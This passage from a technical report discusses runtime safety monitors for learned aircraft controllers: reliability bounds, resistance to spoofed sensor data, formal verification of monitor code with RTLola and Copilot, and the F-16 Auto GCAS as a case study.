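where D is the number of demands per hour, m is the chance that the monitor misses a demand, l is the chance that it responds too late, N is the number of needless interventions per hour, and h is the chance that one of them causes harm.

Suppose there is one demand per 1,000 hours, the miss rate and late rate are each 1 in 1,000, and needless interventions are as in the example above. Misses, late responses and needless interventions then each contribute 10⁻⁶ an hour. The total is 3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, or at most 0.3% over 1,000 hours. Eliminating misses entirely would reduce the total by only a third.

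Like the simpler product of demands and misses, this bound contains D, so it still depends on the learned component.

Al-Eryani objects to such models mainly because of attackers. Engineers can measure the rate of random errors, but an attacker can choose to cause an error when it will do the most damage. A miss rate from ordinary testing therefore provides no information about deliberate interference.

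### False data that passes the checks

The input manager rejects a position that jumps by 50 metres, but an attacker could shift the position slowly. If the reported position falls behind the true one by half a metre every second, it is 30 metres wrong after a minute. The monitor would then place the aircraft 27 metres before the line when it was already 3 metres past it. The reported speed would be 9.5 metres per second while the wheels showed 10, a difference that worn tyres or poor calibration might also explain.

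Al-Eryani proves when a monitor can withstand this kind of attack. The proof assumes noise-free measurements and a monitor that intervenes only after it calculates that the trigger threshold has been crossed. If an attacker can corrupt up to q measurements, the monitor stays reliable only if it could still calculate the safety-relevant quantity after losing any 2q of them. To protect against one corrupted position source, the aircraft needs three complete sources, so that one remains after any two are lost. With only two, the monitor can detect that they disagree but cannot identify which is false.

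Three satellite receivers would not meet the condition, because one transmitter on the ground could make all three report a false position. Combining satellite positioning, wheel sensors with a map, and radio beacons beside the taxiway would come closer to meeting it.

A monitor with too few sources can still be safe if it brakes whenever any plausible reading puts the aircraft near the line. The attacker could then stop the aircraft but could not send it onto the runway. Al-Eryani describes this as exchanging a hidden safety failure for a visible loss of service. This is a good exchange on a taxiway but a much less attractive one for an aircraft that cannot stop.

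Encrypting and signing the data solves only part of the problem. Al-Eryani studies mobile phone networks, where an attacker can create real congestion that the phones then report accurately. Every message is genuine, but the attacker has still shaped the information the controller receives.

### Whether the monitor's code does what its designers meant

A monitor with the right limits can still contain a programming mistake. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes validation, which checks whether the monitor enforces the property people wanted, from verification, which checks whether the final code matches the monitor's specification.

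Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues study both steps for an air taxi in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*. They work at the German Aerospace Center, the CISPA research centre and the air taxi company Volocopter. Other aircraft broadcast their positions, and the monitor checks these because a collision avoidance system should not rely on them until a second sensor has confirmed them. The researchers assign levels as F3269 does, giving the monitor the highest level that the function requires.

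The detailed requirements are written in RTLola, a formal language for monitors. For example, the rule that the broadcast data must be validated every ten seconds becomes an instruction to count the validations in the last ten seconds and raise an alarm if there are none. A compiler checks the specification, works out how much memory it needs, and turns it into ordinary program code. The compiler also copies each requirement's identification number into the code, so a reviewer can trace from the requirement to the code and back.

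The study goes through 16 DO-178C objectives and explains how RTLola would help meet each. For six, the only explanation is that automatic compilation ensures compliance. The study does not ask for special credit for this, and the code would still go through ordinary reviews and tests. Developers could save more work by qualifying the compiler as a trusted tool, but the study leaves that and the certification of the switching logic for later.

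The paper's own example shows why those reviews matter. One requirement is that the error in another aircraft's bearing must not exceed 0.8 degrees when that aircraft is more than 14 nautical miles away. The printed specification is met when the error is *greater* than 0.8 degrees, so it would raise the alarm for accurate data and accept inaccurate data. The printed code contains a separate mistake. It takes the arctangent of one number, where the specification takes the arctangent of a whole fraction. For an aircraft 15 nautical miles away, the specification gives 0.0135 radians and the code gives about −1.55.

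These may be slips in preparing the figures, and they do not undermine the study's account of the certification process, but they illustrate the two kinds of error. The reversed comparison is a validation error, because even a perfect compiler would reproduce it. The misplaced arctangent is a verification error, because the code does not match the specification.

Scott and colleagues have built a tool that finds errors of the second kind. It works with Copilot, a monitoring language that NASA uses on experimental drones and rovers, and checks each monitor after the compiler has turned it into C code. Their example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and turns on the heating if the average is below 18°C. The proof has two parts:

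1. At the start, the five values in the C program's memory match the five values in the specification.
2. If the values match at one step and both versions receive the same new temperature, they raise the same alarms with the same values, and their memories still match at the next step.

Together, these show that the two versions match however many temperatures arrive. This step-by-step matching is called a bisimulation. The tool also checks that the C code cannot crash, or that it crashes only when the specification would. It usually needs no help from the user, though it sometimes fails to finish a proof.

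The tool found several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe use of memory and wrong C code. In one case, a function that returns the sign of a number returned 1 for zero instead of 0. A monitor that used this function to check whether an aircraft was moving could have treated a stationary aircraft as a moving one. The project took just under a year, which is short for this kind of work. Its results are a reason not to accept "the compiler is automatic" as evidence by itself.

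The proof covers an intermediate form of the program, which the compiler then turns into machine code, so developers still have to test that last step. The proof also cannot show that the specification is sensible. For example, if the temperature drops suddenly from 19.5°C to 17°C, the average falls below 18°C only after four cold readings, and whether that is soon enough depends on the building.

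Formal methods can also help find errors in specifications. *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees* (2021) extends Lola, a language closely related to RTLola, so that engineers can state what they assume about the inputs and what must then be true of the monitor. An engineer could assert that the bearing alarm stays off whenever the error is within the limit, and trying to prove this would expose the reversed comparison. Someone still has to think of the right assertion, so a regulator should expect people who did not write the specification to review it.

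### The F-16 ground collision system as a test case

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 is probably the best evidence that runtime assurance works outside the laboratory. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and, if it predicts a collision, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. The US Air Force began fitting it to operational F-16s in 2014, nearly two decades after the 1995 study in which pilots helped set its thresholds.

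Its three requirements, in their order of priority, correspond to different parts of the evidence.

| Requirement | What the evidence has to show | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | A takeover never puts the aircraft in more danger than it was in before | A sudden climb during aerial refuelling |
| Do not impede | Pilots can fly low and dive steeply without needless takeovers | A recovery that starts several seconds before it is necessary |
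| Avoid collisions | The recovery clears the ground from every trigger state | A late trigger or a wrong terrain height |

Under this order, the system must not start a recovery when a subsystem it relies on has failed. A pilot who loses navigation data in cloud therefore also loses the protection, just when flying into the ground has become more likely. Designers accepted this because a pilot can still fly the aircraft. If only a learned controller is flying the aircraft, the same rule could leave nothing to prevent a crash.

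Ground collision avoidance is also unusually well suited to flight testing. Engineers can raise the terrain in the system's map by several hundred metres and have a pilot dive at the imaginary ground. This tests the prediction, timing and recovery on the real aircraft with plenty of room for error. It does not show that the map is accurate, so engineers must check the map separately against surveyed heights.

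By the early 2020s, the Air Force had credited Auto GCAS with saving roughly a dozen pilots in real emergencies. Some had lost consciousness, and most would presumably have died without the system. But this count is weak evidence of reliability, because twelve demands without a miss support only a miss rate below about 22%, and the count omits crashes the system should have prevented but did not. Evidence that the system rarely misses has to come from the simulations and flight tests.

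The record also transfers only partly to learned controllers. The F-16 can carry a map of the terrain because terrain doesn't move, but a stored map can't show where other aircraft or a baggage cart will be. The pull-up takes a few seconds and normally ends with a capable pilot back in control. A monitor that rescues an aircraft from a learned controller might have to return control to the same network that just flew it towards the ground, and that network would probably make the same mistake again.

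Pilots also want to avoid the ground and rarely rely on the system to do it for them. A network has no such caution unless its training provides it. In the pendulum experiments, agents that learned from the safe actions the monitor substituted for theirs kept proposing unrecoverable ones. A network like that could require the system to intervene more often in a day than a fleet of F-16s does in years, so the monitor's misses and the wear on the recovery equipment would matter far more.

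The Air Force added Auto GCAS to aircraft whose pilots it had already selected, trained and tested, and it did not train them less because of the system. The saves are strong evidence that a monitor can prevent deaths when a well-qualified controller makes a rare mistake. To justify accepting less evidence about a learned controller with these saves, developers would have to show that the monitor works just as well when the controller is poorly understood and often makes mistakes.
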